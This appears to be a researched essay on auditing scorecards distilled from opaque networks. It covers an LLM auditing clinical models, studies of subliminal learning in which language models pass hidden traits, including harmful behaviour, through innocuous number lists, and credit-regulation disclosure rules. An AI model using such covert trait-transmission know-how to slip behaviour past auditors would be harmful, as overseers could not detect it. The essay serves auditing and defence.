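Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model could do this. They used the records of 19,435 stroke patients from a trial in 36 countries and trained eight models to predict death, or death or dependency, within six months. The eight comprised logistic regressions, additive models, ensembles of trees and neural networks. Liu and Yang then made three faulty copies of each, for 32 models in total. Each copy had one of three faults:

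- The model underestimated the risk of a subgroup by 1 unit of log-odds, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%.
- It reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as drowsiness.
- Its predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each model three times. It could submit invented patients and see the predictions, but it couldn't see the model's workings or patient outcomes. Nobody told it that some models had planted faults. It found the fault in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. All three failures were on the same logistic regression, which had the smallest of the reversed effects.

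A program that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the faults found all 24. It had an advantage because they knew which kinds of fault to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the language model's instructions also named the three kinds of fault, so neither result shows how well an auditor would find a kind that nobody had described.

The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their preset test, which mostly required an average effect of at least 0.25 log-odds. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, typically one of the many small steps in a tree-based model. About 15% of the 1,089 described something they could not find in the model. The language model made more reports per run about faultless models than about faulty ones (17.3 against 10.0), so a long list of problems did not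 indicate a faulty model.

Each run also produced a surrogate. On average, the surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, but they were hard to read, with a median of 128 terms. The language model's second task was to list relationships in the eight original models that a doctor wouldn't expect. Liu and Yang tested these relationships on patients who joined the trial later, and counted a relationship as holding if it was statistically significant in the predicted direction.

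| Source of the relationships | Number proposed | Held in later patients | Held, among those that first passed a check on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 601 | 11% | 33% |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% | 23% |
| Random pairs of inputs | 348 | 6% | 12% |
| Regressions on the training data | 101 | 28% | 30% |

Some of the relationships that failed may be real but too weak to detect. Still, the language model's list did only about twice as well as random pairs, even though its surrogates show that it had read the models accurately. The models contained noise from their training data, so an accurate reading included that noise. The regressions, which never involved the opaque models, did better with a shorter list of strong candidates. After the check on the training data, the two lists did about equally well and contained nearly all of the same relationships.

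A scorecard is easy to read because it is its own complete description. But if it copies a network like these, some of its lines may be patterns that would fail in later patients, and only patient data can identify them. A query audit might also miss an inherited error. The planted faults were large and most contradicted medical knowledge, whereas an error such as a €40 charge for renting is small and sounds reasonable.

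### Looking for traces in the training data

An auditor who has only the training data can sometimes tell that a model supplied the labels. A column of risks such as 0.173 can't be a record of who defaulted. Yes-or-no labels are harder to identify, but they may be too consistent to be real outcomes. If two borrowers have identical entries and each has a 5% risk of default, their outcomes will differ 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), so the chance that 100 such pairs all match is about one in 20,000. A network that uses only those entries gives both borrowers in a pair the same label, so perfect agreement would strongly suggest that a model did the labelling. If the network also used facts missing from the table, its labels could differ within a pair and the check could fail.

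Finding out what the labels contain is harder, and research on language models suggests that inspecting them may not be enough. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. After training, the copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The same happened with other animals and with trees, and a model trained on a misbehaving model's output also picked up harmful behaviour. Neither language models nor the researchers, who read many examples by hand, could reliably detect the traits in the data.

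They prove a theorem that helps explain this. It applies when the teacher and student are neural networks that start from the same parameters, and a simplified version is short. Suppose training moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. For any input, let g list how much the output changes when each parameter rises slightly. The teacher's output then changes by about g·Δ, the sum of the products of matching entries. A student that takes one small step of size η to copy this output, using squared error, moves its parameters by η(g·Δ)g. To see how far this goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

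η(g·Δ)g · Δ = η(g·Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards the parameters that make the teacher prefer owls.

The published version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), reports that the effect occurs only when the two models share a base model or have base models that behave alike. It concludes that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from.

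Later work has relaxed that condition. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student model to copy unrelated extra outputs of the teacher on random noise. The student learned to recognise digits even when its hidden layers started from different values or had a different design, but it did no better than guessing when its final layer for naming digits didn't match the teacher's.

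### How far hidden traits travel between models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested the number experiment on many pairs of small language models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted a success when a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than did any student in a control group, whose teachers had no such preference. By chance, the success rate would rarely have exceeded 2% to 6%, depending on the comparison.

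| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median rise in the animal's probability among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting values, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting values, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
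| OLMo: different starting values, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Between Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

So traits can pass between unrelated models, but usually in a much weaker form. Exceptions included a 61-point rise between two Pythia models that shared neither starting values nor data order. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed long training that also damaged the student's language. Cloud and colleagues probably missed such effects because they are small and irregular, whereas Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students.

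The researchers also traced part of the hidden signal to how often the teacher used each number. They built artificial lists with the same frequencies and no other pattern, and these lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. An auditor could measure such frequencies, but a person reading the list would not connect a slight excess of certain numbers with owls.

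*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that an auditor with the right model can recover the message. If instructions to a known language model produced the data, in theory no other instructions make that data more probable. The paper's method searches for instructions that make the data almost as probable and has the model put them into words. The recovered text named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven standard search methods never did. In these tests the auditor used the same model that produced the data. This corresponds to having the lender's network and not just its scores.

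Scores alone can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model with a favourite animal as a judge to score lists of invented words or numbers, and trained student models to write lists that scored well. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preferences shifted slightly but measurably towards the judge's animal. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

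### What a short list of named inputs rules out

All of these students were neural networks. No one appears to have published a test of subliminal learning on a decision tree, an additive model or a scorecard. But there is a separate argument that a short scorecard leaves little room for it.

In a neural network, the same hidden layers help produce every answer, so training on numbers can change answers about owls. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) show that when a network has separate final layers for two tasks, training on one can affect the other only through the hidden layers they share. A scorecard has no hidden layers, and the list g from the theorem contains only the applicant's own entries: 1 for the constant, the number of missed payments, and 1 or 0 for renting. A training step on an applicant who doesn't rent therefore leaves the points for renting unchanged.

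A card also can't encode a trait that its inputs can't express. A card with ten yes-or-no lines can distinguish only 1,024 kinds of applicant, so an auditor can list the score for each one, and no untested combination is left to produce unexpected behaviour later.

The argument has three limits. First, a card can still contain the teacher's errors on its listed inputs, as it does in the points for renting. An auditor can see the points, but nothing marks them as errors. Second, the argument fails if a neural network produced one of the inputs. The card's line for "aggressive letter" is short and named, but the network behind it has hidden layers that could have learned something from its own teacher. Third, the argument weakens as the model grows, because a tree with thousands of leaves can give special treatment to a rare combination of facts that no one thinks to check.

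### Testing for a particular teacher

If an auditor suspects a specific teacher, they can use a statistical test that Chen and Du (2026) describe for language models in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*. The auditor trains 50 models on the suspected teacher's worked reasoning and 50 on reference answers from elsewhere, then measures how well each of these models and the audited model predict the teacher's reasoning. If the audited model predicts it better than all 50 models trained on the reference answers, the p-value is 1/(50 + 1), or about 0.02.

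With a Qwen model as the teacher and Llama models as suspects, the test correctly classified every model as distilled or independent. Single answers provided almost no evidence, and the two groups separated only when Chen and Du combined the results from 500 questions. To use the test, an auditor needs questions from the suspect's training data and must know how the developer trained the model. The comparison also favoured the test, because the independent models had learned only from reference answers. A model trained on another teacher's reasoning might be harder to distinguish from one trained on Qwen's.

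A scorecard provides much less evidence for such a test. An auditor could fit many cards to the network's scores and many others to repayments, then see which group the lender's card resembles. The cards fitted to scores would charge about €40 for renting. With 1,000 loans, about one in ten of the cards fitted to repayments would charge at least that much by chance, so a €40 charge would be weak evidence that the lender's card was fitted to the network's scores. A better network would leave even less evidence, because the two groups of cards would be nearly the same.

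### Retraining without the teacher

An auditor can learn more by retraining the student without the teacher and comparing the two versions. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) shows why this comparison needs controls. The task was to identify which web service an encrypted connection belongs to. Abbasi built two teachers of nearly equal accuracy, an ensemble of five neural networks and a single wide network. A much smaller network then learned from the ensemble, the wide network, or only the true labels.

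Each model also rated how unfamiliar a connection looked, and Abbasi measured how similarly the students and teachers ranked the connections. The student trained without a teacher had a correlation of 0.749 with the ensemble and 0.707 with the wide network. An auditor who looked only at resemblance might have concluded that the ensemble taught it. The correlation with the ensemble was probably higher because an ensemble averages its members' ratings, which brings them closer to what any model would give.

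After subtracting this baseline, Abbasi found that each distilled student moved towards its own teacher, by 0.007 for the ensemble and 0.026 for the wide network. This happened only when the teacher's probabilities were softened, which makes the differences between unlikely answers more visible. Without softening, the teachers' labels were almost the same as the true ones, and the students learned nothing specific to their teacher.

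The students also acquired a weakness. The student trained alone had a higher AUC than either teacher at detecting unfamiliar services that resembled familiar ones, but learning from the ensemble lowered the student's AUC from 0.846 to 0.788. In a separate experiment, Abbasi gave a teacher an artificial clue to the right answer, which made the teacher overconfident. Its student became slightly overconfident too, even though the clue was not among the student's inputs.

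The lender's auditor could use the same design by fitting one card to repayments, one to the scores of the lender's network and one to the scores of a different network with similar accuracy. A penalty for renting that appears only on the card fitted to the lender's network probably came from that network. If the penalty appears on both distilled cards but not on the one fitted to repayments, the two networks may share an error, or there may be too little repayment data to show a real effect.

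Retraining can also test contributions other than labels, which the comparison of two cards with identical lines would miss.

| What the network supplied | What the retraining uses instead |
|---|---|
| Labels | Recorded repayments |
| Artificial borrowers | Real borrowers |
| Estimates of missing incomes | A simple stated rule, or a separate line for "income missing" |
| Features, or the choice of features | Features that staff define and choose without the network |
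| Decisions about whom to accept | Applicants accepted at random |

The auditor should change each of the opaque model's contributions to the training data separately to see which matters, then change all of them together, because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. If the opaque model both labelled the applicants and estimated their incomes from their postcodes, replacing only the labels would leave postcode information in the income column.

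A difference between the two cards doesn't show which is better, so the auditor has to test both on outcomes that neither has used.

Rare outcomes make this comparison much weaker. If five of the 20 defaulters in a sample from FICO's home equity portfolio fell into one bin of the retrained card, that bin's weight of evidence would have a margin of error of about 0.76. The teacher could have doubled or halved the odds of default in that bin, and the auditor couldn't tell.

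## Would current rules and audits reveal the opaque model?

An auditor can retrain the lender's card without the network only if they know there was one. As of December 2026, none of the main rules in force in the European Union or the United States clearly requires the lender to tell them. The closest is a European duty to document training data, which doesn't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Other rules cover refusal letters, refusal rates or the training data of generative AI.

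### Reasons for a refusal

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders have to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the letter can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

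Suppose the lender refuses someone because of the card's €40 charge for renting. The letter can accurately give "housing status" as the reason, and the lender doesn't have to add that the charge came from a network's mistake about one postcode.

The rule is stricter if the card is a surrogate, meaning that the network still makes the decisions and the lender takes its reasons from the card. The letter might then give renting as the reason for a refusal that depended on the postcode. Because the network never scored renting, the letter would break the rule, however high the card's fidelity.

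The case is less certain when a network fills in missing incomes as people apply. "Income" may not be an accurate name for a figure estimated from a postcode, so an applicant could argue that the letter is misleading. But if the network only labelled past applicants, it ran before this person applied, and there is no reason to mention it in the letter.

The law firm Krieg DeVault explains that a lender can't justify breaking the rule by saying its technology is too complicated to understand. The CFPB published circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how the duty to give specific reasons applies to algorithms and sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, but the regulation still imposes that duty.

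Another change removed a possible route back to the network. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the "effects test" ended on July 21, 2026. That test could make a neutral criterion unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group and the lender couldn't justify it. Renting could be such a criterion, and a lender asked to justify the €40 charge would have had to look for evidence in its repayment records. But in November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*.

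Colorado will go further than Regulation B from January 1, 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has now adopted detailed rules. If the law covers the card, an applicant could see an income they never reported and ask where it came from. The network's scores for past applicants would stay hidden, because they are not data about this applicant.

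The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements (SpringLex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, calls the right essential for accountability. The lender could probably comply by giving the applicant the card and their points, since the retired network played no part in this decision.

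It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets August 2, 2026 as the general starting date but postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX, which is not listed as postponed. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

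EU data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that this information includes the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. For the lender's applicants, this again covers only the card, unless an opaque model also processes their data when they apply.

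### The European file on training data

The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, so developers of credit-scoring systems will have to manage their training data and keep a technical file. The European Commission's *Article 10* lists what data management must cover. Several items describe what the network did, but none mentions a model as the source of labels.

| Article 10 covers | What that means for the lender |
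|---|---|
| The origin of the data | The target values are the network's scores, not records of repayment |
| Labelling, cleaning and enrichment | The network scored past applicants and estimated missing incomes |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | A score stands in for an actual loss |
| Possible bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs | If the network approved loans, it determined whose repayments the lender could observe |
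| Gaps in the data | Nobody knows how refused applicants would have repaid |

A careful developer would name the network in the first two entries, but a less careful one might write "labels: internal risk scores, 2024". That is true, but a supervisor reading it wouldn't learn that the scores came from a neural network. Article 10 also requires data to be as complete and free of errors as possible. That could encourage the lender to have a network fill in missing incomes, because a table with estimates looks more complete than one with blanks.

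The technical file has to describe how the developer built the system. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4*, this includes pre-trained systems or tools from third parties, where relevant. A lender that bought its teacher's scores from another company would have good reason to name the supplier. An in-house network should still appear among the methods and steps of development, even though it isn't a third-party tool.

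The annex, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires the file to give the assumptions behind the main design choices and state what the system is designed to optimise for. Either could reveal the teacher. For the lender's card, an honest statement of what it optimises for would be "agreement with the network's scores". The annex also calls for datasheets covering the training data's provenance and labelling procedure. A developer who fully meets these requirements will disclose the network in the file.

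However, applicants and the public have no right to see the file. Authorities can ask for it, but the developer of a credit-scoring system normally assesses its own compliance, so an outside expert may never read it.

The duties also start late. The rules for high-risk uses, such as assessing loan applications, were due to apply in August 2026, but Euronews (2025) reported a proposal to postpone them. The postponement became law in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, 2026. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national supervision weren't ready. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the group that includes credit scoring. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, puts full application of the Act in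 2028.

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules start, until their design changes significantly. A lender that introduces its card in 2026 and doesn't change it might therefore never need a file.

The card might also be too simple to count as AI. The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, and Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some basic statistical methods. There is a good case that the Act covers a card whose points came from training and which a computer applies, but the case is weaker if a clerk adds up the points by hand. The Act would cover the network if it were still scoring applicants, so replacing it with a scorecard could take the lender's system outside the law.

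Even where the file reveals the network, it may not contain independent evidence that the card is accurate. The Act requires accuracy testing, and its Article 10 applies to test data as well as training data, but the Act doesn't expressly require outcome data. If the lender tested the card against the network's scores and called the result accuracy, it would be reporting fidelity to the network. A supervisor could object that the network's mistakes are errors in the test data, but only after noticing that the labels came from the network.

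### Guidance for American banks

For 15 years, American banks followed supervisory guidance called SR 11-7 when they built and tested models. On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew the 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, along with other documents listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

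The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. A bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, although supervisors can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

The guidance defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method and excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". The old definition, which Sullivan & Cromwell quotes, did not include the word "complex". A loan officer uses a ten-line card by doing simple arithmetic, but the card's points were produced statistically. The guidance excludes rule-based processes only if no statistical theory underlies them, and it is unclear whether the same condition applies to arithmetic. A bank could therefore argue that its card isn't a model. That would be a poor reading of the guidance, because the risk comes from how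 the bank chose the points rather than from adding them up.

If the card does count as a model, the guidance covers two of the three properties well. Under "conceptual soundness", the bank assesses and documents its assumptions, modelling choices and selection of data, which should reveal the network. Under "outcomes analysis", the bank compares the card's predictions with what happened, which provides independent support. The guidance also recommends looking for assumptions and data that several models share. A bank that used one network to train cards for car loans, mortgages and credit cards would have good reason to record the connection, because one error could affect all three.

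A review could also miss the network. The new guidance describes an inventory of models under development or in use, which leaves out a retired teacher network, whereas the 2011 guidance included recently retired models. The new guidance also accepts comparison with other models as a practical way to assess conceptual soundness. If the bank compares the card with its teacher network, close agreement shows only that the card reproduces the network's behavior.

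The guidance does not cover generative AI, so if a language model labelled the applicants' letters or wrote the tests in a decision tree, the bank has to rely on its own general controls for that step. Davis Polk (2026) reports that the agencies promised to ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

One binding American rule does depend on outcome data. Under Regulation B, a lender can score applicants' age only if its scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The Federal Reserve (2010) explained that such a system must be based on data comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable period. A card fitted to the network's scores for made-up applicants would probably fail, because nobody observed whether those applicants were creditworthy. Chi and Birbil's card, which takes off two points for being 52 or over,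 has a better claim to pass this part of the test because they fitted it to real borrowers' behavior.

But BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* points out that the test matters only for systems that use age. A lender can avoid the test by deleting the age line from its scorecard, without changing how it chose the other points.

### Audits of outputs

New York City requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. The law doesn't apply to lending, but it shows what an audit of outputs can find. Since July 2023, employers covered by the law have had to publish the results of a bias audit done within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of people in each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share in the group selected most often to get the impact ratio.

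Suppose an employer uses the lender's rule about aggressive letters to screen job applicants, with the same error rates and incomes as before. The rule rejects 110 of every 1,000 applicants in group A and 150 in group B, so it selects 89% and 85%. The impact ratio for group B is 85/89, or about 0.96. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, so this one would look reassuring even though the language model wrongly flags harmless letters three times as often in group B.

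The audit would detect a large difference whatever its source, even if nobody understood the language model. But it can't show why a difference exists, and it doesn't measure whether the selected people did well in the job. The law also lets candidates find out the type and source of data collected for the tool, but an employer could answer "application letters" without mentioning how a model labelled them.

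Compliance may also be low. Wright and colleagues looked for public documents from 391 employers in 2024 and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether it covers their tools.

### Rules that ask about synthetic data

Two disclosure rules deal with synthetic training data directly. Neither would cover the lender's card.

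The first is in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It has applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must publish a summary of their training content on a Commission template. The template requires them to state whether they trained the model on data that AI generated for them and, if so, to identify the models on the market that produced it.

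An equivalent entry for the lender, "Target values: generated by our credit network, version 3", would reveal the teacher. But the lender's card performs only one task, so it isn't a general-purpose model. If a language model labelled the letters, its provider would have to publish a summary of that model's training data, but the summary wouldn't mention the lender or the card.

The second rule is California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level description of their training data, covering its sources, any cleaning or other processing, and whether they used synthetic data. They may explain what the synthetic data was for, but they don't have to name the model that produced it. A scorecard produces points rather than text or images, so AB 2013 doesn't cover it either.

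These laws focus on large generative models because they mainly address concerns about copyright and the use of people's data. As a result, a company may have to disclose synthetic data used to train a chatbot but not synthetic borrower records used to build a scorecard for loan decisions.

### Voluntary records

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed the best-known format for documenting data. It is a list of questions about why someone created a data set, what it contains, and how they collected and labelled it. One question is whether the values were observed directly, reported by the people concerned, or inferred from other data, as with "model-based guesses for age or language". A follow-up question is whether anyone checked the inferred values. Honest answers would reveal both the network's scores and its estimates of missing incomes.

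Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a model's intended use, its performance for different groups, and the data used to train and evaluate it. A lender could complete every section without mentioning the network, because the cards have no separate entry for a teacher model. The network would appear only if the lender described it in the section on training data.

Lineage records show how each item was made from earlier ones. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, links items such as tables and models to the activities that produced them and the people responsible. In the lender's case, the chain would run from the card to the table of scores used to fit it, then to the network, and then to the repayment records that trained the network. An auditor could follow this chain even if the lender had retired every model except the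 card.

All these formats depend on someone filling them in. In 2024, Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Among the 100 most downloaded data sets, 86.0% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards on the same site and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out evaluation and limitations. This is somewhat encouraging for traceable origin but discouraging for independent support.

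Both studies measured whether sections had been filled in, not whether the contents were true or mentioned a teacher model. The Data Provenance Initiative traced more than 1,800 text data sets to their sources and found that hosting sites had left out the licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong one for others. Banks rarely publish the files for their scorecards, so the public can't tell whether those files are better.

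### What each regime covers

The table shows how each regime would apply to the invented lender's card where possible. For rules limited to hiring or generative AI, it shows what they require of the systems they cover.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Readable function | Traceable origin | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reasons for refusal | In force | Partly: factors, not points | No | No |
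| US test for scoring age | In force | No | Partly | Yes, but only if the card uses age |
| US bank guidance | In effect, not binding | Partly | Yes, if the card counts as a model | Yes, if the card counts as a model |
| Colorado's AI law | Starts January 1, 2027 | Partly: the applicant's data | Partly: may expose filled-in values | No |
| New York City's hiring audits | In force, hiring only | No | No | No: only compares selection rates |
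| AI Act: Article 10 and technical file | Starts December 2, 2027 for credit | Yes, for authorities | Yes, for authorities | Partly: testing, but not necessarily on outcomes |
| AI Act: right to explanation | Unclear | Partly | No | No |
| AI Act: training summary | In force, general-purpose models only | No | Yes | No |
| California's AB 2013 | In force, generative AI only | No | Partly: no need to name the teacher | No |
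| Datasheets, model cards and lineage records | Voluntary | Partly | Yes, if complete | Partly |

A short record could fill most of the gaps. The lender would need to write it while the network and its scores still exist, and keep it with the card:

- **What the card was fitted to.** For example, "scores from the credit network, not repayments".
- **Every model that shaped the data.** The record should give its version, its owner, the data that trained it, and whether it supplied labels, records, missing values, features or decisions about which cases to include.
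- **Which values came from a model.** A marker beside each estimated income would let an auditor separate it from the incomes that applicants reported.
- **The card's role.** The lender should state whether the card explains the network or replaces it, and update the entry if that changes.
- **Where the network and its scores are stored.** Without the scores, an auditor may be unable to trace the charge for renting to the postcode.
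- **How the card performed on outcomes that no model supplied.** This entry should include the number of cases, the results for each group and who is missing, such as refused applicants.

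## Does this amount to laundering the opaque model's assumptions?

A lender that keeps no record of its network could face the accusation that it has laundered the network's assumptions. The comparison with crime is about ten years old. In 2016 the programmer Maciej Ceglowski told a conference that machine learning is "like money laundering for bias", as Rubel, Castro and Pham recount in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. Criminals launder cash by mixing it with the takings of a legal business, so that nobody can tell which notes came from crime. Applied to the lender's card, the accusation has three premises:

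1. An assumption of the network survives in the card.
2. People who rely on the card can't tell that the assumption came from the network.
3. They give the card trust that they would have refused the network.

If all three are true, the assumption has gained people's trust without anyone having checked it.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is usually true, but assumptions may survive in a quite different form. In the postcode example, the network's error became a €40 charge for renting, even though the network itself didn't treat renting as a risk. The network's sound assumptions survive too, and nobody would object to those.

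The second premise is true of any scorecard taken by itself. People can't tell from the points on Chi and Birbil's card that no network was involved. Whether they can find out depends on what records the developer kept and who can see them.

Little direct evidence supports the third premise. FICO recommends distilled scorecards to hesitant businesses, and students in Lünich and Keller's study rated simpler explanations as fairer, but neither fact establishes that people who would refuse a network would accept a scorecard that copies it.

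The argument also needs a fourth premise, that the reason for distrusting the network applies to the card as well. If a regulator objected that loan officers couldn't calculate or predict the network's scores, the card solves that problem and deserves the extra trust. But if the regulator objected that nobody had checked the network's estimates against repayments, the card has the same problem. Laundering occurs when people assume that solving the first problem also solves the second.

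### Hiding a teacher and forgetting one

Suppose a lender knows a regulator would object to postcodes, so it leaves the postcode off the card but keeps whether the applicant rents, expecting that to act as a proxy. Barocas and Selbst call this masking, meaning the deliberate use of an algorithm to hide discrimination. At a second lender, the analyst who built the network leaves, and a year later the network is gone. A successor finds a column called "risk_final" and fits a card to it in good faith. Renters pay the same €40 at both lenders, but only the first lender meant to hide anything.

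Rubel and colleagues define a related wrong, agency laundering, in which a person or organisation uses some process to avoid answering for its own decisions. In the lender's case, their five conditions would be:

- The lender is morally responsible for its lending decisions.
- It gives another process, such as the card, a part in causing them.
- It presents that process as neutral, reliable or otherwise good in a way that matters morally.
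- By doing so, it obscures its own part in the results.
- It therefore fails to account properly for decisions that are its responsibility.

Intent is not one of the conditions. One of their examples is the Houston school district, which used secret software to rate teachers and dismissed many who were rated ineffective. The district defended the software as a reliable measure of students' progress, which is not the same as a teacher's contribution to that progress. The district also would not correct a single teacher's score, because that would have meant paying for a new analysis of every teacher.

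The second lender's forgetting is not agency laundering in itself, but it becomes so if an applicant asks why renting costs €40 and the lender answers that its scorecard is objective. It would then be vouching for a number whose origin it doesn't know. If it instead admits that it doesn't know and promises to check, it has accepted responsibility for the number.

The two lenders also need different remedies. A duty to keep records would have helped the second lender's new analyst, but it would do much less about the first lender, which would write its own records. So an outsider would have to compare the first lender's card with repayments.

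### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against keeping an opaque model and adding a second model to explain it. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. Staff also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

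Opaque models also make it hard to allow for facts outside the data. COMPAS, the American reoffending score, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also requires more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a card with ten entries, the chance is about 10%.

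A distilled replacement avoids all these problems. The decisions come from the card itself, so it can't be an inaccurate description of them, and a loan officer can see what it leaves out.

But Rudin's argument also casts doubt on the need for a teacher. Rudin denies that accurate models generally have to be opaque, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. On records from Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin's explanation is that limited data usually fit many models almost equally well, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. A lender with plenty of repayment records could therefore look for a good card directly.

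The method behind those three rules shows how little a good algorithm can do about bad labels. It searches for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the accuracy the developer would give up to save one rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth adding. "Misclassified" means the list disagrees with the label in the table. If a network supplied the labels, the algorithm would return the best short copy of the network's answers, with a proof that no other list does better by this formula. A reader might take that proof as evidence that the rules predict repayment.

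Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019) warn in *Transparency As Design Publicity* that developers can similarly mislead the public about an opaque model's "normative features" when they interpret its decisions after the fact. In the lender's case, people would naturally assume that the card was built to predict repayment, when it was built to agree with the network.

Rudin writes that trusting an automated system in medicine also means trusting the whole database behind it and the way people processed it. One network for reading x-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and identified the equipment rather than the disease. Rudin also accepts opaque models during development, for instance to find out what accuracy is achievable. But a teacher, unlike a benchmark, can set a card's points, even all of them. A distilled card therefore answers Rudin's objections to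 explanations, but it meets the wider standard only if the lender has good reason to trust the labels.

### How a model connects to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan puts less weight on whether people can read a model. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding something through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents.

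Sullivan's first example is a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling, which needs only a checkerboard and two kinds of coin. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though every coin would stay in place if just 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. Anyone can follow each move. But at first the model showed only that mild preferences could segregate a city, and limited evidence that they had actually done so came years later.

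Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

| Model | Can people follow it? | Evidence connecting it to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling's checkerboard, when new | Yes | None yet |
| Network that recognises skin cancer in photographs | No | Strong: doctors already use a mole's appearance to decide what to do |
| Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records | No | Partial: it seems to track doctors' decisions to order tests as well as disease |
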